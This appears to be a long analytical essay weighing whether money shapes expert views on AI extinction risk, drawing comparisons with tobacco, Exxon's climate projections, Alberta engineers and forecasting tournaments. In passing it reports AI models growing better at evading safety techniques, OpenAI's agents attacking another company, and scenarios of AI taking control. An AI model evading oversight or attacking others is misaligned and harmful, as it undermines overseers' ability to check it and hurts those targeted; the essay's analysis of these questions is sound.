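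The opposite accusation is that companies warn of extinction because it benefits them. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues this in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on automated decision-making in Europe. He begins with the American cigarette executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies have found a better trick. They talk about hypothetical future harms so that politicians neglect existing ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes.

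Most of Kayser-Bril's evidence concerns timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction and praised the voluntary rules American companies had drawn up. Kayser-Bril says she was pushing to weaken the AI Act a few months later.

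One would expect this sequence if the warnings were a diversion, but also if companies had lobbied against the Act in the ordinary way and the warnings had made no difference. Kayser-Bril doesn't think anyone planned the strategy in secret, and suspects executives noticed how well the story worked. His comparison with nuclear power weakens his case. He observes that the nuclear industry has always minimised the danger of catastrophe, presumably because fear of accidents is bad for business. He needs to explain why the same fear would be good for business in AI.

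Several sceptics argue that alarm about AI serves technology companies' interests. In his 2023 letter *Existential Risk?*, Ng wrote that regulators who spend their time on extinction are not passing rules on privacy, transparency and monopoly that would be less convenient for those companies. He also objects to rules that shut out cheaper rivals. LeCun accuses AI executives of spreading fear to capture their regulators. Huang thinks that companies calling for a slowdown want protection from legal liability. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have," he said, according to Financial Express.

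In one of these versions, the companies use fear to avoid regulation, and in another they use it to get regulation. A company could want both if it welcomed rules that burden its competitors and feared rules about its own data. But if the charge covers both companies that ask for rules and companies that resist them, neither behaviour can be evidence against the charge. To test it, an accuser has to say which rule a company wants and check whether the company lobbied for it.

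The usual reply to the marketing charge is that the warnings are older than the companies. Altman's 2015 essay is weaker support for this than it looks, because he was planning OpenAI within months of publishing it. Facebook, now Meta, provides better evidence against the charge. According to a book by Cade Metz that Lovely quotes, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, hoping to get Musk to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg worried that lawmakers would think companies like his were about to do the world harm. So at least one large company expected talk of dangerous AI to bring unwelcome regulation. Zuckerberg brought some of his researchers to support him, including LeCun. LeCun's opposition to the warnings therefore long predates his stake in AMI Labs, though he was working for Facebook at the time.

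### What Anthropic told investors

A company that uses fear of extinction to attract investors would presumably do so in its share offering, so Anthropic's offering is a useful test. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. The company also says that its models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, which may reduce its ability to measure how well they are aligned.

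The full sentence is more cautious than the headlines. It says that researchers, regulators and others have raised concerns about what sufficiently advanced AI could do without adequate safeguards. It gives no probability and does not say whether the company agrees. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot" to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Mowshowitz takes the risk of extinction seriously and may have wanted a stronger warning. Still, the sentence contrasts clearly with Hubinger's public estimate of more than 10% within ten years.

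*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But companies have a legal reason to disclose anything that might go wrong, since investors who were warned of a risk will find it harder to sue over it. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says that long lists of risks are common (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The prospectus is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe their own warnings, and better evidence that they did not expect fear of extinction to sell shares.

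They did promote the power of the technology. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the filing describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. This is recursive self-improvement, the process that Amodei said in September could outrun people's ability to control AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, accuses Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about the process while boasting of it to investors. Both statements could be sincere, since an AI system powerful enough to be very valuable might also be dangerous. But anyone who hears only one of them will misjudge what the company is telling people.

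Anthropic also has a commercial reason to look careful. It told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its finances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A narrower version of the marketing charge is therefore still plausible. Even if the company does not profit when people believe that AI will kill them, it could profit if they believe that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic is the most careful company building it. The warning did not frighten many investors away, and the shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day.

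On the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. The signatories disagree sharply about AI. They include Tegmark and Nate Soares, who think it could cause human extinction; Gary Marcus, who is sceptical of that danger; and Guillaume Verdon, who advocates building AI as fast as possible. They can agree that Anthropic's warnings serve the company without agreeing on whether the warnings are true.

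### Money on the side that warns

The Center for AI Safety has interests of its own. It asks the public for donations, and its two best-known statements, in 2023 and 2026, brought it a lot of attention. In *AISN #86*, an issue of the centre's own newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report that the second statement has more than 1,000 signatories.

A few wealthy donors have paid for much of the field. Open Philanthropy, which has funded AI Impacts, drew most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has been another large donor. Both men invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, so they paid for research on the danger while owning part of a company that might cause it. These investments could tempt safety organisations to go easy on Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety evidently did not go easy on it, which is some evidence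 that the people who warn about AI are not a single interest group.

Authors have an incentive to state their conclusions dramatically, whatever those conclusions are. Soares co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *AI Snake Oil*. Neither book would have sold as well under a more cautious title.

### Lobbying beside public statements

If companies use fear to obtain regulation, we would expect them to support proposed rules on dangerous AI. The best-documented proposal is California's Senate Bill 1047, which Lovely calls the first real attempt to impose binding AI safety rules in the United States. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

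| Company | What its leaders have said about the risk | Record on binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction | Opposed Senate Bill 1047 |
| Google | DeepMind's leaders have said that AI could cause extinction | Opposed Senate Bill 1047 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg called fear of a takeover "more hysterical" than valid | Opposed Senate Bill 1047 |
| Nvidia | Huang gives a 0% chance that the world ends in 2030 | Huang argues that no new regulations are needed |
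| Anthropic | Amodei puts the risk at 10–25% and calls for slower development | Publicly supports stronger oversight; critics say it tried to weaken bills in California and New York |

The companies disagree far more about the risk of extinction than about whether governments should impose binding rules on them. OpenAI and Meta opposed the same bill, although OpenAI's chief executive had warned of extinction and Meta's had mocked the idea. This counts against the theory that companies raise fears to bring about regulation, at least regulation of this kind. It fits Kayser-Bril's theory better, since a company that wanted to talk about the danger without accepting any constraint would act this way. But opposing one bill does not prove that a warning was insincere, because people can believe in a danger and still think a particular bill is a bad way to address it.

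The evidence about Anthropic is more contested. Mint reports that the Center for AI Safety accused the company of trying to weaken the bills, but what one side calls weakening, the other may call correcting a badly drafted clause. Nobody disputes that Anthropic revised its own safety policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Because that commitment bound only Anthropic, while a law would also bind its competitors, the company gave up the kind of constraint that would have put it at the greatest disadvantage.

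### What people gave up

People can sound alarmed without giving anything up, so sacrifices may reveal more about what they believe. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said that he wanted to speak about the dangers of AI without considering how it would affect the company. His warnings since then support that explanation. But he was 75 and already famous and well off, so he gave up little by leaving. His warnings may also have added to his fame, since people pay more attention to a scientist who says that his own invention could end the world. His resignation is good evidence that no employer is dictating what he says.

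Coxon gave up more than other researchers who have resigned over safety. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. The others left after years of work, presumably with their shares. Coxon pointed out that he no longer gained from a higher valuation of Anthropic, which refutes the suggestion that he was advertising the company. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but they are a poor explanation for his post, which also accused OpenAI and said that many people there had not grasped what was at stake.

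A less flattering reading is that Coxon gave up his shares to gain an audience. He was a little-known 27-year-old researcher, and he was soon giving interviews to CNN and the Wall Street Journal. But he probably could not have predicted this, since most resignation posts attract little notice.

Coxon's evidence is also less specific than the publicity suggests. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to compete would lead to. He is a good source on the mood inside two laboratories, but he did not report a test result or hidden accident that outsiders could use to judge how large the danger is.

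Axios reported that some people called Hubinger's support for Coxon calculated "fear marketing" before the share offering, while others called it a blunder. A blunder seems more likely. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligent system and was not clearly on track to get one, which a company is unlikely to advertise. David Sacks, an investor close to President Trump, responded to the resignation by saying that the offering "must be paused" until someone had investigated Coxon's claims, a reaction Anthropic is unlikely to have sought.

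Worried people have also joined AI laboratories. In the week that Coxon left Anthropic, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. He thinks that people will permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment, and that most people could die as a result. Coxon also believes in the danger, so anyone who judged their beliefs by these career moves alone would be wrong about at least one of them.

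In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI firms signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Concern about the speed of development therefore goes well beyond a few people who resigned, though most employees may not share it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic alone employs about 5,300 people, so even if every signatory had worked there, they would have made up only about a fifth of its staff. Signing a letter with many others is also a smaller sacrifice than resigning alone. The signatories might also gain from a slowdown, because employees with shares in today's leading companies would benefit if no competitor could overtake those companies.

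### Companies that pause

OpenAI gave up money, or at least time, when it paused some of its training in 2026 and shelved a planned release. It may have been putting safety ahead of revenue, but it also had ordinary business reasons to be careful, because its agents had attacked another company and customers, courts and regulators were watching. Direct Message News reports that in November Senator Bernie Sanders welcomed a lawsuit in which California accuses OpenAI of endangering the public. Like a carmaker's recall of cars with faulty brakes, the pauses may show only that OpenAI had a faulty product, and not that it fears for the survival of humanity.

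Amodei's call for a slowdown is harder to interpret. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will admit independent evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. Russell offers a sympathetic explanation. He told AFP in February 2026 that every head of a major AI company wants to "disarm", but that anyone who did so alone would lose to competitors and be thrown out by investors (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). A cynic would say that Amodei can safely promise to slow down because he does not expect the others to agree, and that if they did, the leading companies would keep their lead.

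Part of Russell's explanation does not fit Anthropic after its share offering. Mowshowitz describes a special share that gives the founders jointly 50.1% of the votes on normal matters, however many shares the public buys, so ordinary investors cannot outvote them on those matters. The founders still face competition, and they chose to commit the company to roughly $800 billion of spending on computing power, which would be hard to pay for without rapid growth, even as they warned about the speed of development. When he rang the opening bell, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe. That promise is weaker evidence than whether the company delays a profitable model while its rivals carry on.

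Anthropic has already accepted one large loss on principle. It refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a risk to national security. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute could significantly harm its reputation, whatever the courts decide. A cynic could answer that the refusal pleased its staff and some of its customers. The refusal does make it harder to claim that Anthropic never puts anything ahead of revenue, but because it concerned surveillance and weapons, it is only indirect evidence of how sincerely the company fears extinction.

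### What they say in private

Internal documents, like those on oil companies' climate research, would be the best evidence of whether AI executives are misleading the public, but most of the available evidence is second-hand. Lovely writes that several people have reported that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, thinks AI could kill everyone and dismisses efforts to prevent this as "speciesist". If so, Page believes the danger is real and does not mind it, a possibility that neither side considers in its accusations.

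An employee at one of the leading companies, who reported discussing the subject privately with "basically everyone relevant", told Lovely that the concern was usually genuine. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes Coxon's claim that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press, although he has heard the same people express fear in private.

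If Coxon is right, executives understate their fear in public, whereas the marketing charge implies that they exaggerate it. But both witnesses work or have worked in places where people talk about catastrophe all the time. Colleagues there may express more fear than they feel, just as employees elsewhere may express more enthusiasm. Neither witness reported on Nvidia or Amazon, where a difference between private fear and public reassurance would matter most to the accusation that money makes people dismiss the risk.

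## Fossil-fuel engineers and climate change

The accusation that money makes AI researchers dismiss the danger draws much of its support from the history of climate change, which is better documented than the AI dispute. Scientists have measured the warming, researchers have surveyed engineers in an oil-producing region, and journalists have obtained an oil company's internal papers. Many of the engineers seem to have sincerely doubted that people were causing a serious problem, but the company publicly questioned what its own scientists were telling it.

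### Five positions among Alberta's engineers

The best data on the engineers come from Alberta, a Canadian province where the petroleum industry is the largest employer. *Science or Science Fiction?* (Lefsrud and Meyer, 2012) analysed 1,077 answers to a 2007 survey of the province's 40,000 licensed engineers and geoscientists. More than 99% of respondents agreed that the climate was changing, according to *Risk Management Approach Could Motivate Climate Change Action* (Lefsrud and Meyer, 2013), a summary for general readers. The respondents disagreed about the cause and what to do, and Lefsrud and Meyer sorted them into five groups. Two of the groups' names refer to the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty under which industrialised countries agreed to limit their greenhouse gas emissions, or to the regulation it called for.

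| Group | Share of respondents | View of the cause | View of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Supporters | 36% | Human activity, and the science is conclusive enough to act on | Support mandatory action |
| Regulation Activists | 5% | Several causes, and the UN climate panel's models may be inaccurate | Want more rules and better enforcement |
| Anthropogenic Fatalists | 17% | Partly human, but the issue is too complex and all the information is biased | Think no action would work |
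| Natural Fatalists | 24% | Natural cycles, and climate science is fraudulent | Think it is ineffective and see no urgency |
| Economic Optimizers | 10% | Natural and human, but the cause matters little | Oppose it because it costs too much |

The shares add up to 92%, so the remaining respondents presumably fitted none of the groups. Natural Fatalists and Economic Optimizers, who together make up 33.7% of respondents, both deny that climate change is a serious problem, but for different reasons. Natural Fatalists reject the science, while Economic Optimizers can accept that people are warming the planet and still object to the price of stopping. AI sceptics vary in a similar way, since some think an AI catastrophe is nearly impossible and others mainly object to neglecting present harms.

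The groups also differed in how they argued. According to the University of Alberta's account of the study, Economic Optimizers and Regulation Activists were the most likely to present themselves as experts. Together they made up 15% of the respondents, so anyone who judged the profession by its most confident members would have learned mostly about those two groups. Kyoto Supporters, the largest group, were the least likely to attack other people's credibility.

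### Employer, rank and discipline

If self-interest affects opinion, people who depend on oil should be more likely to deny that climate change is a problem, and those with the most to lose should be the most likely to deny it. The survey results match both predictions.

| Respondents | Share who were Natural Fatalists or Economic Optimizers |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 33.7% |
| Government employees | 22.6% |
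| Oil and gas employees | 43.1% |
| Geoscientists | 50% |
| Top managers in oil and gas | 63.3% |

But 56.9% of the oil and gas employees were in neither group, whereas almost all the tobacco-linked reviews denied the danger. The lie factor λ used for those reviews roughly measures the difference. If the oil and gas employees would have answered like the government employees had they worked elsewhere, then 0.226 + 0.774λ = 0.431, so λ is about 0.26, compared with 0.93 for the tobacco reviews and 0.10 for the auditors. For top managers it is about 0.53.

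Even after a discount of this size, an oil engineer's opinion is still some evidence. In the worked example, an independent expert had a 0.8 probability of dismissing a risk that was not serious. If government engineers did the same, a dismissal from one of them should lower a listener's estimate of the probability that climate change is a serious problem from 20% to about 7%, and a dismissal from an oil and gas engineer should lower it to about 11%. Since climate change is a serious problem, both engineers would mislead the listener, but the oil engineer would mislead him less because he would trust her less.

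These values of λ assume that the whole gap comes from self-interest, which is doubtful. Opinion also varied with age, sex and discipline. Top managers in an oil company are probably older, and more often male, than its junior staff, so some of the apparent effect of rank may be due to age and sex. Selection could also contribute, if engineers who worry about the climate avoid oil companies or are promoted less often in them. But Alberta's government earns money from oil, so its employees may be biased too, in which case these values of λ would be too low.

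Respondents in every group said they felt no pressure. This is mild evidence against deliberate misstatement, since people hiding their opinions from an employer would probably have felt some. It is not evidence against motivated reasoning, which the E-Settle agents barely noticed in themselves.

Only about 2.7% of the province's engineers and geoscientists answered, and they were self-selected. If those who deny the problem were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, their true share would be 27% in oil and gas and 13% in government. The gap would remain, so self-selection distorts the percentages more than the comparison. It could have created the gap only if sceptics in oil and gas were especially keen to reply, which is possible because the subject affects their work more directly.

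### How a survey of engineers became a poll of scientists

In February 2013, James Taylor of the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, wrote about the Alberta survey on the Forbes website. He claimed in his headline, as Islam (2013) quotes it in *Climate Change Denial*, that a majority of scientists were sceptical of a global warming crisis. The blog Power Line repeated his claim that only 36% of geoscientists and engineers believed in such a crisis and treated it as a serious blow to "climate alarmists".

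Taylor did not mention that every respondent worked in Alberta or that most of the association's members worked for the petroleum industry or its regulators. Scholars and Rogues' *Heartland Institute’s James Taylor falsely claims a new study rejects climate consensus* (2013) points out that 84% of the respondents were engineers, though Taylor called them "scientists" 19 times. Lefsrud and Meyer sent him a correction, which Scholars and Rogues reprinted. They wrote that their survey was not representative even of the people it covered, and that most respondents thought humans had at least some part in climate change. Taylor had reached his majority by counting everyone except the Kyoto Supporters as a sceptic, including the Regulation Activists, who want the strictest rules of any group.

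Taylor made a mistake similar to the one Etzioni later made with his poll about superintelligence, and he also misdescribed who had answered the survey. Islam replied that the survey was like asking the tobacco industry's scientific advisers about the risks of smoking. That comparison is also too strong, since many of the oil and gas employees did not deny the problem, but Islam was right to question who the respondents were. They were engineers and geologists, whose expertise is not in climate.

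### Agreement by closeness to climate research

*Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) repeated a survey of Earth scientists that Peter Doran had helped run more than a decade earlier. The first survey went to 10,257 people at universities and government laboratories, mostly in the United States, and 3,146 replied. One question was whether human activity is a significant contributing factor in changing global temperatures.

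| Respondents to the first survey, published in 2009 | Share who answered yes |
|---|---|
| Economic geologists | 47% (48 of 103) |
| Meteorologists | 64% (23 of 36) |
| All Earth scientists | 82% |
| Climate scientists who publish mainly on climate change | 97% (75 of 77) |

Economic geologists study deposits of minerals and fuels, so self-interest could explain their answers. It doesn't explain the answers of the meteorologists, who forecast the weather and had no obvious stake in oil, yet were far less likely than the climate specialists to accept a human influence. Only 36 meteorologists answered, so the true share who accept it could be anywhere from about 48% to 80%, but even 80% is well below the climate specialists' 97%. People used to thinking about days, or about millions of years, may find a change over decades unconvincing for reasons unrelated to pay. That would also explain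 some of the scepticism among Alberta's geoscientists.

When Myers and colleagues repeated the survey in 2019, agreement had risen from about 80% to 91% among all Earth scientists and had also reached 91% among meteorologists. Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger*, written by one of the team, singles out the change among economic geologists as especially interesting. Hoptown Chronicle's *Meteorologists and economic geologists join other earth scientists* describes both formerly sceptical professions as firmly on board. Economic geologists continued to depend on the fossil fuel industry during those ten years. Self-interest may have delayed their agreement, but did not prevent it once the evidence was strong enough. Some of the change could also have come from younger scientists replacing older ones.

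Agreement that rises with expertise does not prove that the experts are right, because it would also rise if people who already feared climate change became climate scientists, just as people who fear AI become AI safety researchers. Myers and colleagues found 98.7% agreement among 153 confirmed climate experts, and 100% among those who had published at least 20 papers on climate change in the previous five years. A sceptic could say that only people who already feared climate change would publish that much. The best evidence against this explanation comes from climate scientists whose employer would have preferred a different result.

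### What Exxon's scientists projected

Exxon, which became ExxonMobil when it merged with Mobil in 1999, employed climate scientists from the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers from the company. Twelve of these contained a total of 16 temperature projections, made between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists produced 12 of the projections with their own models, usually alongside academics, and took the other four from outside research.

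Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures that followed. Ten of the 16 projections (63%) were statistically consistent with those temperatures. The share rises to 75% after adjustment for actual greenhouse gas emissions, and to 83% if each graph or table counts once, however many scenarios it contains. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 academic and government projections from the same period.

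Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% means a perfect match and 0% means no better than assuming the temperature would never change. The company's own models averaged 72%. The projections that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988, which did much to make global warming a public issue, scored between 38% and 66%.

Exxon's managers could therefore have learned about as much from their own staff as from anyone. The company told the public something else.

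| Subject | What company scientists reported | What the company or its chief executive said in public |
|---|---|---|
| When human-caused warming would be detectable | Around 2000, give or take five years (reports from 1979 to 1985) | Uncertainty still limits any judgment of the human role (2004) |
| Whether climate models are any use | Projections with an uncertainty of about 21%, which excluded no warming | Projections rest on unproven models or "sheer speculation" (1999) |
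| The effect of 600 rather than 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide | About 1.3°C more warming (1982) | Nobody really knows, because the models are not good enough (2015) |
| A coming ice age | Carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in 150,000 years (1977) | The same prophets of doom were predicting an ice age in the 1970s (1997) |

An internal memo from 1988 set out the strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. This is much better evidence of misstatement than a difference between two groups of experts, but it does not show that every executive was lying. Lee Raymond, who ran the company when it made several of these statements, may have persuaded himself that his own scientists were overconfident. A company can also mislead people without anyone lying, by promoting executives who sincerely doubt the science and letting them speak publicly. The scientists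 did not hide their work, since five of the 12 documents were published scientific papers.

Supran and Oreskes have a stake in this too. They disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, testified at public hearings and supported campaigns for investors to sell their fossil fuel shares. In PIK's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran called the result the "nail-in-the-coffin" of ExxonMobil's claim to have been falsely accused. Their stake is a reason to be somewhat wary of how they chose the public statements. Readers don't have to trust them as much about the projections, because the documents are in public archives, including one that ExxonMobil provides, and anyone can compare the graphs with the temperature record.

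Exxon's projections stayed accurate despite the conflict of interest, as did the private estimates of the house advisers in Pittsburgh. The company's scientists had measurements and well-understood physics, and they reached nearly the same answer as university scientists. That agreement answers sceptics who think climate scientists only found what they were already worried about. It also means that a salary from a company with a stake in the answer does not always distort technical judgment.

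### Midgley and the fear of one's own death

People who defend AI researchers against the comparison with fossil-fuel engineers often point out that an oil engineer near retirement could expect to die before the worst of climate change, whereas human extinction would kill everyone at Meta and Nvidia. The researchers therefore all have a strong reason to judge the risk correctly.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply with the example of Thomas Midgley, the American engineer who introduced leaded petrol. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with the lead he insisted was safe. Their second example is the statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker whose work people used before Congress in the 1960s to argue that cigarettes might not cause lung cancer. Fisher died of colon cancer, which is 39% more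 common in long-term smokers than in non-smokers. That figure implies about a 28% chance that smoking caused his cancer, so he is a weaker example than Midgley.

Midgley probably believed what he said about lead, or he would have handled it more carefully. His case shows that an expert can be sincere and still wrong about a danger to himself, so fear of one's own death is not a reliable cure for bias. But Yudkowsky and Soares chose him because he was wrong, and engineers who correctly thought their inventions were safe don't make memorable stories. One case is not enough to estimate how often that fear fails to correct bias, and it gives no reason to think that an AI sceptic is making the same mistake.

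People who distrust the warnings also draw on the history of corporate deception. Kayser-Bril compares the AI companies that talk about extinction to the cigarette executives of 1953, which makes those companies the deceivers, whereas in the comparison with oil the deceivers are the sceptics. Both industries did mislead the public, so each side can cite a case where people like its opponents turned out to be wrong.

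Yudkowsky and Soares do not think Midgley's case explains the behavior of the heads of AI companies, because many of them admit the danger. They instead point to explanations including founders' optimism, a culture used to extreme risks, and a failure to feel the force of what one is saying. They also describe a selection effect: the people who founded OpenAI in 2015 were not among those who expected aligning a superintelligence to be as hard as launching a rocket.

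Yudkowsky and Soares's harshest comparison is with bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei's 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong is at least 10,000 times as high. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, executives like Amodei are reckless. This is a different charge from the one against oil engineers, because an executive who accepts a 25% risk and carries on may be doing something terrible without denying the risk or getting the facts wrong.

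### Who else can study the danger

Most climate scientists worked for universities and governments and could measure carbon dioxide and temperature themselves, so they could study the climate without the oil industry's permission. Someone who distrusted Exxon in 1985 could have asked these scientists and heard much the same projection that Exxon's managers were hearing in private.

Someone who distrusts AI companies today has fewer other experts to consult than someone who distrusted fossil-fuel companies about climate change. AI companies own the most capable models and largely decide who may examine them before release. Many computer science professors take the companies' money, and most AI safety researchers, the nearest equivalent to climate scientists, entered the field because they already feared the danger. Anthropic has promised to admit independent evaluators, who would help if they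 can publish what they find.

The accusation against the oil engineers does not apply directly to AI researchers, because the engineers rejected the findings of an established science outside their own field. An AI researcher who dismisses the risk of extinction is disagreeing with some of his colleagues about a question that no independent science has answered.

### What anyone can measure

Climate projections begin with a quantity that scientists can measure. Carbon dioxide traps heat, and Supran and colleagues use a simple formula for how much extra heat an increase will trap:

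extra heat = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀) watts per square metre

C₀ is the starting concentration of carbon dioxide, C is the later one, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the concentration doubles, the extra heat is 5.35 × ln 2, or about 3.7 watts per square metre. A climate model converts this into a temperature rise, allowing for the heat that the oceans absorb, and people can later check the result against thermometer readings. Official reports became more definite as the record grew. In 1996 they said that "the balance of evidence" suggested a human influence, and by 2021 they called it "an established fact" (Harper, 2021, *New research shows the scientific consensus has strengthened since 2009*).

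Nobody has a formula that turns an AI system's test scores into a probability that people will lose control of it. Russell's argument contains no measured quantity that would put that probability at 1% rather than 50%. Researchers can count incidents such as the Hugging Face attack and see whether they become more common or more serious, but inferring the risk of extinction from those incidents still takes judgment.

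Concerned experts could object that AI in 2026 should be compared with climate science in 1980. Human-caused warming was not yet detectable then, and anyone who insisted on detecting it before acting would have waited until about 2000. This is a good reply to sceptics who want to see measurable harm before taking any precautions. It gives less support to anyone's p(doom), because Exxon's scientists in the early 1980s had estimated how much warming would occur and when, with margins of error, rather than only arguing that it was possible. Most of their estimates turned out to be about right.

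The lack of measurements also leaves more room for bias in opinions about extinction from AI. Exxon's scientists had little room to reinterpret their evidence, and their climate projections stayed close to those of academics. Self-interest could therefore distort sincere opinions about AI, on either side, more than it distorted Exxon's projections.

### Builders and their expertise

An engineer can know how to drill for oil without knowing how the atmosphere will respond to burning it. Scientific American's *Experto Crede* reports an analysis finding that most scientists who dispute global warming lack expertise in climate science. Listeners could discount those scientists' views for that reason alone, without asking who paid them.

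The same objection is much weaker against LeCun and Ng. The danger that Russell describes would come from the behaviour of the AI system itself, and people who have spent decades training such systems should know something about how they behave. Their expertise covers only part of the question, though, because whether a hostile system could manipulate people into running its power stations depends on people as much as on machines. They also have no experience of a superintelligent system, since nobody has built one. Hinton and Bengio also know how to train neural networks, and a listener who gives LeCun credit for helping to invent the technology has to give them the same credit.

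### What insiders say and whether experts agree

Exxon reassured the public while its own scientists were warning their managers, whereas the heads of the frontier AI laboratories have warned the public themselves. Supran and colleagues know of no occasion when ExxonMobil told investors how much carbon its studies implied people could still burn while keeping warming below 2°C. Anthropic at least mentioned existential risk in its prospectus. Nvidia is more like Exxon because its chief executive has denied the risk, but nobody has produced an internal Nvidia document that contradicts him.

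The opinions of ordinary AI researchers also differ from the Alberta pattern, in which the share who denied the problem was nearly twice as high in oil and gas as in government. The few surveys that compare AI researchers in companies with those in universities have found no clear gap, but they included too few company staff to rule one out.

The two cases differ most in how far the experts agree. Someone who denied human-caused warming in 2009 was disagreeing with 75 of 77 climate specialists. Many well-qualified researchers share the AI sceptic's view, since a quarter of those in AI Impacts' 2024 survey put the risk at 1% or less. The number of concerned researchers still matters, because most of the field gives a probability that would be alarming in any other branch of engineering. But AI researchers mostly agree only that they cannot rule out a catastrophe, whereas climate scientists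 agreed that humans were causing warming.

### Where the comparison holds

Alberta's engineers are a reasonable model for how a job might affect what AI researchers sincerely believe. Their case suggests that there could be a moderate effect, possibly larger among senior managers, and that the people affected would not notice it. Exxon is a reasonable model for how an AI company might behave if its own research became bad for business. Its example gives outsiders a good reason to ask for internal test results and to give leaked memos more weight than speeches.

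The comparison with fossil-fuel engineers cannot show that AI sceptics are wrong. The Natural Fatalists' employers became a useful explanation of their mistake only after temperature measurements and climate research had shown that they were mistaken. Nobody can yet show in the same way that LeCun is mistaken, so anyone who calls him the equivalent of an oil engineer is assuming the answer to the question that he and Hinton are arguing about.

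The Natural Fatalists thought that climate science was fraudulent, much as some AI sceptics think that warnings about extinction are a way to raise money or win regulation. The Natural Fatalists were wrong about climate scientists, but the oil engineers' errors do not show that AI sceptics are wrong about AI companies or about AI itself.

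## Forecasting tournaments and structured debates

Superforecasters are generalists who were among the most accurate forecasters in past tournaments, mostly on political questions whose answers were due within two years. They have no evident stake in AI. When researchers gave superforecasters and AI experts the same questions, the superforecasters were less worried about existential risk from AI. If money were the main reason people dismiss that risk, the superforecasters should have been more worried.

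### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who pioneered research on superforecasters, and his colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), which organised it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part. The experts included AI researchers from companies and universities, specialists in other dangers such as engineered diseases, and people who study existential risk in general.

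*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and after another round of debate everyone submitted individual forecasts again. Participants debated 59 questions in all.

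The organisers could pay for accuracy on questions that would soon have answers, but not on extinction by 2100. For distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. They also paid for written arguments that persuaded others.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the median forecasts for AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined. The table's first two rows compare superforecasters with the AI experts, and the last two compare them with all the experts.

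| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI reduces the human population below 5,000 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Any cause kills more than 10% of people within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Any cause reduces the human population below 5,000 | 6% | 1% |

The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters were still less dismissive than the best-known sceptics, since their estimate of 0.38% is 38,000 times Ng's. The experts' and superforecasters' figures exclude futures in which billions of people survive but permanently lose control to AI, so both probably understate how much existential risk the participants saw overall.

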